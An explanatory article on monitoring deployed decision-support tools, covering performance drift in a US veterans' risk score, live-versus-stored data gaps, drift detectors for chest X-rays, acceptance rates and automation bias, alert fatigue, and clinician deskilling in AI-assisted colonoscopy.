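*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the performance of the Care Assessment Needs score had changed over time. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the score to identify patients likely to enter hospital or die within 90 days. The researchers took one score per patient each December from 2016 to 2020, recalculated it with the original coefficients and checked the outcomes the following March. This gave 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans.

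Patients in the top tenth of scores counted as high-risk. Between the first and last years, the PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, the share of patients without the outcome whom the score flagged, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, equivalent to 18,288 more false positives. The share of patients with the outcome also fell, from 3.76% to 2.97%.

The rates in the next table are calculated from the study's yearly counts. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flagged. Because of rounding, the first and last PPVs are 0.1 percentage points below the published figures.

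| Year of score | Outcome frequency | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47.3% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 47.8% | 14.2% |

The PPV follows the outcome frequency closely, and Bayes' rule shows why:

PPV = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ [sensitivity × frequency + false positive rate × (1 − frequency)]

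With the 2016 values for sensitivity (48.4%), outcome frequency (3.76%) and false positive rate (8.5%), the PPV is 18.2%. If only the frequency changes, to 2.97%, the PPV becomes 14.8%. The rarer outcome therefore accounts for about 3.4 points of the 4.0-point fall in PPV.

Even the remaining 0.6 points are mostly not due to worse ranking. Because the cut-off is a percentile, the score always flags about 10% of patients, however healthy they are. When fewer patients have the outcome, more of the flagged patients must be false positives. With the flagged share fixed, the rule becomes simpler:

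PPV = sensitivity × frequency ÷ share flagged

Combining the 2016 sensitivity with the 2020 frequency gives 48.4% × 2.97% ÷ 9.99%, or 14.4%. The small drop in sensitivity accounts for only about 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 18,288 extra false positives also result from the fixed cut-off.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) remained stable, which supports this reading. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so the score could still rank patients about as well as before. However, for the patients who mattered most, those with the highest predicted risks, the predicted probabilities no longer matched how often the outcome occurred.

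The calculation assumes that the score still separates patients with the outcome from those without it as well as it did in 2016. It also doesn't explain why the outcome became rarer. Patients may have avoided hospitals during the pandemic without being any healthier, and care prompted by the score may have prevented some admissions.

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and they associate the later changes with the pandemic. But the largest yearly fall in positive predictive value, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019. The study's two shorter comparisons both miss this fall because one ends with the 2018 scores and the other begins with the 2019 scores. The outcomes for December 2019 were measured in March 2020, so most of the 90-day period came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. The pandemic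 therefore doesn't fully explain the changes. Kolla and colleagues also note that better data and new diagnostic criteria can change how often an outcome is recorded.

The researchers found marked shifts in 19 of the score's inputs, including outpatient visits, telehealth use and blood tests. They retrained the model without the inputs they had associated with drift, but this did not reduce the drift in any measure. Retraining could hardly have restored the PPV, because with 10% of patients flagged, even a perfect score could have reached a PPV of only 29.7% in 2020, compared with 37.6% in 2016.

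The change still had practical consequences. Several Veterans Affairs offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, which looks steady at 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who received a visit, the share who survived 90 days without entering hospital rose from 61.2% to 69.1%.

### Comparing live data with stored data

Researchers usually evaluate a model on records from a database, but staff may have corrected or completed those records after the tool gave its advice. Re-running the tool on them can therefore miss a fault in the live data feed.

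*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured this difference at the University of Michigan. The model predicted which hospital patients would develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that often spreads in hospitals. The researchers ran it on live data for a year, then extracted the same patients' data again from the research database. Care teams never saw the scores, so the model could not have affected outcomes by prompting treatment.

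| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, from the database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, from the database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

Comparing the two years from the database gives the "temporal shift", the effect of changes in patients and care. Comparing the two versions of the 2020–21 data gives the "infrastructure shift", the effect of the data feed. The AUROC rose by 0.005 over time but was 0.016 lower with the live feed, for a net loss of 0.011. Retraining on newer patients would have been a poor response, since the loss came from the data feed.

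The evidence for this loss is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss at all. Almost all of the deterioration in the Brier score, however, came with the change of year. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. But the Brier scores were poor from the start. Only 0.7% of the patients in 2020–21 developed the infection, so giving everyone a risk of 0.7% would have scored about 0.007. The model's outputs were useful for ranking patients but were far from realistic probabilities.

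To find the source of the infrastructure shift, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the re-extracted values. Partway through the study, the AUROC on live data was 0.769. Replacing the patients' medication histories raised it to 0.787, the largest increase from any group. Counting discrepancies would have helped little, because 6,178 of the 8,070 inputs differed at least once between the two versions, and many of these differences hardly affected the predictions.

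Some of the discrepancies were programming errors that made the two feeds process the same information about patients' locations differently. Others arose because records change. Doctors cancel or alter medication orders, and the marker for an abnormal laboratory result can appear up to a day after the result. Ötles and colleagues replaced medication orders in their model with records of drugs that staff had given, which change less often. The live feed also failed completely on 10 of 356 days. A hospital that has not saved what its tool received cannot investigate these problems later, because the database may contain only the final version of each record.

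### Monitoring inputs before the outcomes are known

Outcomes can take months to arrive, and expert labels are expensive. Many organisations therefore look for changes in the inputs, which they have immediately.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, using a model that looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. One detector reduced each image to 512 numbers and compared recent images with earlier ones. Another compared the model's outputs, and a third combined both. The combined detector signalled a change some time after COVID-19 arrived, while the model's average AUROC stayed fairly stable.

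The alarm correctly signalled that the X-rays had changed, but it was not evidence that the model had got worse. The stable average doesn't prove that the model was fine either, because in experiments with artificial changes to the patient mix, scores for individual findings moved more than the averages. The "correct" labels also came from a program that read the radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have affected the program's accuracy.

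The experiments also showed how much a detector can miss. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined detector, but it took 30% more patients aged over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference. With 500 images, the detector never found an increase in the proportion of men, even a large one. With 4,000, it found an increase of 40%, but a small hospital could need months to take that many X-rays.

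Input monitoring can also miss concept drift, because a patient's X-ray may look the same as before even though the right prediction has changed. An input shift can matter even if it leaves the model's ranking intact. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that it can change how many patients exceed a treatment threshold, so that a ward suddenly has more patients to treat. Input monitoring is probably most useful for deciding when to collect new labels, as Kore and colleagues propose for cases where labels are slow or expensive to get.

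### Labelling new cases independently

Experts who label new cases should not see the tool's advice or the user's decision. They should also label some cases that the tool did not flag. If a hospital investigates only flagged patients, it will never find the ones that the tool missed.

The sample has to be large enough to detect the suspected decline. Suppose the tool's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 84%. With 200 labelled cases from each period, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±6.6 points, so the hospital could not be confident that accuracy had fallen at all. With 500, it is about ±4.2 points.

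The sample must also match the current patients. Kore and colleagues warn about audits that keep using an old sampling plan. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because its patients used to be 90% male. If its patients become 90% female, the tool's overall accuracy will fall from 93.5% to 81.5%, but the audit will still show about 93.5%.

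A tool's measured accuracy can fall suddenly because the definition of a right answer has changed, even though its advice and the patients are the same. For example, a hospital may adopt new criteria for sepsis or a new system of diagnostic codes. Experts can check for this by labelling a set of old cases under both definitions. If the tool does as badly on the old cases under the new definition as it does on current cases, the definition explains the fall. The tool may still need retraining, but its software and data feed are not at fault.

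### Attributing a loss to particular shifts

Once new cases have labels, statistical methods can estimate how much of the loss came from a different mix of cases and how much from worse performance on the same kinds of case. In this invented example, the tool's overall error rate rises from 8.0% to 16.5%:

| | Share of old cases | Share of new cases | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
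| Routine cases | 80% | 50% | 5% | 7% |
| Complex cases | 20% | 50% | 20% | 26% |

The method of Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compares the two periods on a shared mix of cases. The shared mix gives most weight to cases that are common in both periods. If *p* is a type's share of the old cases and *q* its share of the new ones, its weight is proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*). Here, the shared mix is about 68% routine and 32% complex. The change then has three steps:

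1. Moving from the old mix to the shared mix, at the old error rates, raises the error from 8.0% to 9.8%.
2. Changing to the new error rates, on the shared mix, raises it to 13.0%.
3. Moving from the shared mix to the new mix, at the new error rates, raises it to 16.5%.

The harder mix therefore accounts for about 5.2 points of the loss, and worse performance on comparable cases for 3.3. Real cases do not divide neatly into two types, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to distinguish old cases from new ones. They give the most weight to the cases that it cannot confidently place in either period.

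Researchers tested the method on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. One model, trained on data from West Virginia, was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. The method correctly attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

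The best remedy can depend on which step is largest. Another model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, did badly on the general population mainly because it had not been trained on older people. Collecting data on all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. A third model's training data covered all ages but included too many young people. Reweighting the existing data, without collecting more, raised its accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and third steps is somewhat arbitrary, so it is best to read the two estimates for the mix together.

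Other methods try to identify the variables responsible for a drop in performance. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, estimate how performance would change if only some parts of the data-generating process had changed, and use the Shapley value to divide the drop among those parts. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) gives estimates with confidence intervals and does not require detailed knowledge of how the variables affect one another.

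Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, argue that earlier methods often need such causal knowledge or unrealistically large datasets. Their method tests whether any sizeable subgroup has had a large drop in performance, and then whether a shift in a few variables could explain it. They applied it to a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup comprising 41.8% of the patients.

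The method identified the number of emergency department visits as an input whose distribution and relation to the outcome had both changed. The researchers suspected that the variable no longer meant the same thing, so they checked the data extraction and found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. After they corrected this, the loss from shifted inputs was no longer statistically significant. Simply retraining the model might have left the error in place.

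Retraining the whole model can also do harm. In a second test by Singh and colleagues, on a model of public health insurance coverage, updating the model only for the affected subgroup and variables gave a better overall result than retraining it for everyone, which also made predictions worse for some other people. Both tests, like the West Virginia example, compared two places rather than two periods. The same mathematics applies to a decline over time, but a hospital may have fewer labelled cases from the months after the decline.

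### When the tool has not changed but no longer fits

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. In April 2023, staff suddenly began to override it much more often. Technical staff examined the alert's triggers and how often it appeared, and found no errors in its logic and no changes to the software. Replaying old cases would probably have revealed no problem either.

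Interviews provided the explanation. Around that time, the clinic had switched from requiring masks for everyone to requiring them only around high-risk patients. Most of the overrides came from one site, where the patients and infection rules were more complex than at other sites. Many of its bedside nurses were new, and they felt that checking isolation precautions was the infection control team's job. The alert had originally been for that team and had only later begun to interrupt nurses.

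The investigators recommended showing the alert only to infection control administrators, without interrupting their work. The rise in overrides looked like a change in how people used the tool, but telling nurses to take the alert more seriously would not have addressed the new mask policy or the dispute over whose job it was.

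## How can one tell whether people use an unchanged tool differently?

If replay and re-scoring show no fault in the tool, the next step is to examine how people have used it. The Mayo Clinic noticed the problem with its isolation alert because staff had begun to override it more often. Most decision-support tools leave similar computer records of their use. These records can show that use has changed, but further information is needed to tell whether the change was for the better.

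### What to record

A useful record has a line for every eligible case, including those in which nobody consulted the tool. Otherwise an analyst cannot tell whether people used the tool less or just had fewer cases. Each line needs the tool's version and advice, whether and when the user opened the advice, how long it stayed on the screen, and the final decision.

How often people open a tool limits how much it can help. Suppose a tool adds 10 percentage points to a doctor's accuracy in the cases where she opens it. Her overall accuracy rises by 6.8 points if she opens it in 68% of cases, but by only 3 points if she opens it in 30%. She loses more than half of the benefit, even though the tool is the same and she handles its advice as well as before.

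That calculation assumes she skips cases at random. If she instead stops opening the tool for easy cases, where it added little, the loss is smaller. But the cases in which she still opens it will then be harder on average, so accuracy on them will fall. An analyst who looked only at those cases could wrongly conclude that the tool had got worse.

Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier, has unusually full records of this kind. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to comment on a clinician's notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a safety net for errors. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined system data on every consultation over eight months of 2024 with evidence from 42 staff members.

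*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used the system in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. In July, the rate ranged from 29.3% to 53.7% across the 16 clinics. By September, it was above 60% in seven of them and had reached 80.6% in one. When use grows faster in some clinics than in others, the average quality of assisted consultations can change simply because the mix of clinics has changed.

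Clinicians can also open the tool without acting on its advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of the consultations in which clinicians had used AI Consult, and in 62% they found no change to the notes that they could attribute to the tool. In a parallel study, clinicians said they lost confidence when the advice did not suit local conditions, but the opening rate would not have revealed this because use was rising.

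The time that advice spends on the screen is hard to interpret. A shorter time may mean that users have learned where to look or that they have stopped reading, and a longer time may mean that they were interrupted. Comparing the times for right and wrong advice is more informative. If users once spent 20 seconds on right advice and 40 on wrong advice, and now spend 15 on both, they have probably stopped checking the advice.

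### Why acceptance rates are ambiguous

The most common summary of use is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that people follow. It depends on the tool as well as on its users:

acceptance rate = a·p + (1 − a)·q

Here a is tool-alone performance, p is the share of right recommendations that users accept, and q is the share of wrong ones that they accept, which is the error pass-through. In this invented example, each decision has two options and acceptance falls from 91.5% to 88.0% in three different ways:

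| Per 1,000 cases | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 855 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 91.5% | 895 |
| The tool gets worse | 760 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 88.0% | 840 |
| Users dismiss more good advice | 820 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 88.0% | 860 |
| Users catch more errors | 855 of 900 | 25 of 100 | 88.0% | 930 |

When the tool gets worse in this example, users behave exactly as they did at launch. They still reject 40% of wrong advice, but the tool now gives twice as much of it. Urging staff to trust the tool would be a mistake here, and also where users have become better at catching errors.

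Reviewing the overrides helps only partly. At launch, 40 of the 85 overrides (47%) are justified. That share falls to 33% if users dismiss more good advice. It rises to 67% if the tool gets worse and to 63% if users catch more errors, and few hospitals would have enough reviewed cases to distinguish 67% from 63%. Reviewers also need to check a sample of accepted advice to find the errors that users missed. They can then estimate p and q separately, which gives conditional acceptance, or how often people follow the tool when it is right and when it is wrong.

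If people accept a tool's advice more often than the tool is right, they must be accepting some of its errors, and even a rough figure for the tool's accuracy is enough to estimate the minimum share. For example, if the tool is right in 75% of cases and people accept its advice in 83%, they accept an error in at least 8% of cases. The tool errs in 25% of cases, so the error pass-through, the share of its errors that people accept, is at least 32%.

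### Rising agreement at a British hospital trust

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system for monitoring AI tools that read chest X-rays, partly by tracking how often people agree with the AI. They ran a simulation with old X-rays at two NHS trusts. At each trust, four readers reviewed 180 images in ten sessions over three months and accepted or rejected the AI's output. The study used two commercial AI products, and neither vendor updated its model during the study.

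At the first trust, agreement started at about 72% and showed no trend. At the second, it rose from about 71% of outputs in the first session to 83% in the tenth for a typical reader, according to the fitted model. This trend was statistically significant (p = 0.020), but it is based on only four readers, and the model allowed for differences in their starting levels but not in their trends. One of the four became less likely to agree over time, so the evidence for a general rise is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

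FAMOS also tracks each reader with a cumulative sum chart, a method from industrial quality control. With a reference rate of 70%, every acceptance adds 0.3 to the reader's total and every rejection subtracts 0.7. The total stays near zero for someone who accepts 70% of outputs, but rises by about 18 points over 180 cases for someone who accepts 80%. The chart has limits that the total should seldom cross if the reader's habits are stable. One reader at the second trust came close to the upper limit, but none crossed it.

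In the abstract, Luis and colleagues treat the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice at the expense of one's own judgement. In the results, however, they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish automation bias from well-founded trust without knowing the right answers. The readers may have learned that the AI was usually right on points they had first disputed.

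There are also more mundane explanations. Luis and colleagues did not balance the sessions for difficulty, so some readers may have had easier images later on. Accepting was also less work than rejecting, because readers had to choose a reason from a menu when they rejected. The first trust's experienced radiographers had dedicated time for the sessions, but the second trust's trainee radiologists fitted them around clinical duties and on-call work. The trainees may well have come to prefer accepting because it was quicker.

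Drift is an unlikely cause because the software was stable, but the researchers could not check the AI's outputs over time at the second trust, the only site where agreement had changed. The platform kept the raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract them too late.

### Test cases with known answers

Luis and colleagues could have resolved much of this ambiguity by having experts establish the correct findings for the 180 images. They could then have measured how often readers accepted the AI's correct outputs and how often they accepted its wrong ones. If readers had accepted only correct outputs more often, they would have been learning to use the AI well. If they had also accepted wrong outputs more often, some of the new agreement would have been misplaced.

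An organisation can build such a test before any decline occurs. It can use the cases saved for replay if experts have established the right answers and the tool got some of the cases wrong. Users judge these cases with the stored advice soon after launch and again every few months. Drift cannot affect the results because the advice is frozen, and wrong advice cannot harm the patients because they are no longer waiting for a decision. The organisation can also prepare two sets of cases of similar difficulty and have half of the users start with each set, then switch. This reduces the risk that users remember the cases and prevents a difference between the sets from being mistaken for a change in behaviour.

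A good tool makes few errors in ordinary work, so a test with a realistic share of errors needs many readings to include enough wrong advice. Adding more errors reduces the number of readings needed, but users who keep meeting bad advice will become suspicious and stop behaving as they do at work. If users accept 40% of wrong advice in one round and 60% in the next, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±14 points with 100 readings of wrong advice per round. The margin is wider if a few people supply all the readings.

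*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, tested 50 general practitioners on skin lesions in a single round, with AI advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. In everyday cases with right advice, correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. With wrong advice, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29. The doctors' confidence still rose by 5.7 points after they saw the wrong advice, so asking how sure they felt would not have revealed that it had misled them. A second round a year later could have shown whether they had become more or less careful.

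A difference between someone's assisted and unassisted readings of the same case may not come from the AI, because people sometimes change their minds about borderline cases even without advice. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians graded deposits in neck arteries from written reports. Of 800 readings, 33 were right without AI and wrong with it, and most of these were borderline cases. A repeated unassisted reading would have shown how many such changes to expect without AI. The assistance also cut the physicians' most frequent error from 88 readings to 21, so the 33 readings do not mean that it did harm overall.

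Test sessions also lack the interruptions and time pressure of ordinary work, and several field studies suggest that these matter a great deal.

### Fatigue, workload and old habits

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts after receiving many of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined its causes using records from 112 primary-care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder dropped by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit, and it dropped further when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of newly introduced alerts did not decline over time, and the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Clinicians seemed to be reacting to how many reminders they got at once and how little new information these contained, rather than tiring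 of alerts over time. Adding ten new alerts may therefore reduce clinicians' response to an old one, even though that alert is unchanged.

In the Montreal colonoscopy study, the benefit of computer-aided detection disappeared later in the working day, which fits this account. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports adenomas per procedure as well as detection rates. With the tool, doctors found 0.27 more adenomas per procedure early in the day but only 0.11 more later, and the later gain was not statistically significant.

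The study's data on how much detection improved with each extra minute of inspection are doubtful support for alert fatigue, although the study presents them as such. With the tool, the gain per minute was almost the same early and late (10.5% and 10.1%), while without it the gain fell from 21.6% to 15.3%. The procedure videos would provide better evidence. If doctors tire of the prompts, then as the day goes on they should inspect or remove a smaller share of the growths that the software correctly marks. The published figures do not include that share.

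*The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy* compares two detection systems in more than 3,000 patients. The first had a false-positive rate of 3.2% and the second 0.6%. Doctors found adenomas in 43.4% of patients with the first system, 50.4% with the second and 44.3% with neither. Both systems were highly sensitive, so the researchers suspect that frequent false alarms led doctors to disregard the first. This is plausible, but the systems may have differed in other ways, and the detection rates do not show what doctors did when a prompt appeared.

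Clinicians in an emergency department can use a tool less even when its advice seems good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a decision aid built from several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the share of clinicians' work in which they used the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

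The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED fell by 28% with each hour on shift. If she opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift, she would open it for about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight. Yesil attributes the overall decline to exhaustion. But doctors worked long hours in the first week as well as the last, so tiredness during a shift doesn't by itself explain why use kept falling from week to week. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the tool wasn't worth the time. It did not measurably shorten patients' stays, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units.

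Doctors continued to use SHAKED selectively, with odds of use about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they had not simply given up on it. The quality check makes drift an unlikely explanation for such a large fall, although 100 outputs from a four-week period cannot show whether quality changed during that time.

Kentucky's courts provide an example over a longer period. A 2011 law made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions there. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from the state. Judges changed how they set bail, and slightly more defendants went free before trial, but these changes faded as the judges returned to their earlier habits. Kentucky also replaced its scoring instrument in 2013, so the tool did not stay the same throughout.

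One way to detect a return to old habits is to compare decisions about defendants with the same score. If judges release fewer low-risk defendants without cash bail than they did two years earlier, they may be giving the score less weight, or the low-risk group may have changed in ways that judges can see but the score does not capture. Missed court dates and crime before trial had increased along with releases, so whether the return to old habits made bail decisions worse depends on how one weighs those outcomes against time in jail.

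### Physicians who kept following wrong classifications

In all these examples, people changed how they used a tool. Failing to change can also be a problem, because people may keep following a tool that their own experience should have taught them to doubt. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, it had no effect, and 70% recovered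 with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (drug works) | Experiment 2 (drug useless) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
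| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 patients with the "low sensitivity" label. At the programmed recovery rates, between six and seven more patients would have recovered if all 30 had received it. The physicians' average rating of the drug in that group was almost exactly right, so the label mainly led them to overrate it in the other group. In the second experiment, physicians judged that a useless drug had a substantial effect in both groups.

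The physicians' own choices limited the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the "high sensitivity" patients and left only six or seven untreated. She would have seen about 16 recoveries with treatment and five without it, so the drug would look effective if she counted recoveries without comparing rates. This explanation is weaker for the "low sensitivity" patients. She treated about 11 of them and left 19 untreated, which allowed a reasonable comparison, yet the average rating was still 47.

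Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. The participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. In practice, doctors also have patient histories, colleagues and prior knowledge to draw on. The experiments had no group without labels, and the reported treatment rates covered all 60 patients together, so the results do not show whether physicians were slowly moving away from the classification.

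Still, the results weaken the common assumption in monitoring that users will notice if a tool stops working. A stable acceptance rate may mean only that they haven't noticed. Asking users what they think of the tool is also unreliable. After the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but neither their ratings nor their general attitude to AI predicted how far they had followed its labels.

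### Error pass-through in the Kenyan clinics

Records from the Penda Health clinics help show how clinicians respond to bad advice, because they include the clinician's notes from before and after the AI's comments. In the safety study by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations fully and 42 partly. The error pass-through is therefore 58% when partial adoption is counted and 22% when it is not.

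Agweyu and colleagues compare the 58% rate for harmful advice with the 22% uptake of beneficial advice, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. But clinicians who habitually leave their notes unchanged will produce a high rate for harmful advice and a low one for beneficial advice without preferring either. Suppose a clinician has already prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic and changes nothing after seeing the model's advice. Her unchanged note counts as harmful advice reaching the final notes if the model endorsed the prescription, and as beneficial advice ignored if the model advised against it.

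Agweyu and colleagues later audited the 37 cases that reviewers had flagged as major safety concerns. Most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes, and many were matters of judgement. One reviewer had flagged ten of the 37. A cleaner estimate of pass-through would count only harmful recommendations that differed from the clinician's original plan. Even then, the clinician might already have decided on a change that she had not yet written down.

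*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the later trial of 9,691 patients, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (non-physician clinicians) to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated failure rate was lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

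The harmful advice could still have hurt some patients despite this result. In the safety study, harmful recommendations reached the notes in about 46 of every 1,000 consultations. If one in twenty of those had caused a treatment to fail, there would have been about two extra failures per 1,000 consultations. The tool also removed or reduced an existing risk in about 80 of every 1,000, which could easily have offset those failures. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

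The two studies also tested different versions of the tool. In the 2024 study, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Agweyu and colleagues explain that version 2.0, used in the trial, ran automatically while the clinician wrote and used a newer release of the model. The harmful-advice rate and the pass-through from the first study may therefore not apply to the second.

The trial does include its own check on use. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs in which the tool had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. They considered 918 at least mostly safe and appropriate, 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Although they followed it at least partly in 77% of cases, the experts judged their response unjustified in 716. At least 634 of those responses were to sound advice,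 even if the responses to all 82 unsafe or neutral outputs were judged unjustified. Presumably the experts objected because clinicians had not followed the sound advice fully, so training them to be warier of the tool would have addressed the rarer problem of relying on bad advice.

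## Do people lose the skill to decide without the tool?

Decisions can get worse even if the tool is unchanged and people follow its advice as often as before, because people may have lost skill. After this deskilling, they catch fewer of the tool's errors and do worse when the tool is unavailable.

The loss can be hard to see while the tool is running. Suppose a program marks 80% of the growths in patients' bowels and a doctor removes everything it marks. Working alone, she would find 60% of growths, and she finds the same share of those the program misses. Together they find 92%. If her own rate falls to 45%, they still find 89% together, so a 15-point drop in her rate lowers the joint rate by only three points. The hospital would see the full drop only when she worked without the program.

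People may also miss the tool's errors without having lost any skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39% with the prompts and 71% without them. They could still find most of these cancers unaided. A test for deskilling therefore needs unaided decisions from both before and after people started using the tool.

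### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the Polish study mentioned earlier, includes decisions made without the tool because the equipment at its four centres switched the AI on or off according to the date. The centres introduced the detection program in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial of cancer screening, but the switching also applied to patients who came for diagnostic colonoscopies. The study covers only diagnostic procedures, in the three months before the introduction and a three-month period after it. The later period leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the program.

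The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 procedures before the AI tool was introduced to 22.4% in 648 procedures afterward, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall varied greatly between centres. The later rates in this table are calculated from the study's counts.

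| Centre | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, in which a rate that is high partly by luck tends to be lower the next time. Regression to the mean would not by itself lower the average of all four centres. The fall also varied between doctors. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The statistical model allows doctors to start at different levels but apparently not to change by different amounts, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

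### Other explanations for the Polish result

The recorded differences between patients explain little of the fall. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised detection by about half a point, since doctors find adenomas more often in men. The patients were also slightly younger. At the study's detection rates, each five-point drop in the share aged 60 or over would lower detection by about one point. These changes roughly offset each other. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjusting for age and sex, and by 30% without adjustment. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so unrecorded differences could matter more.

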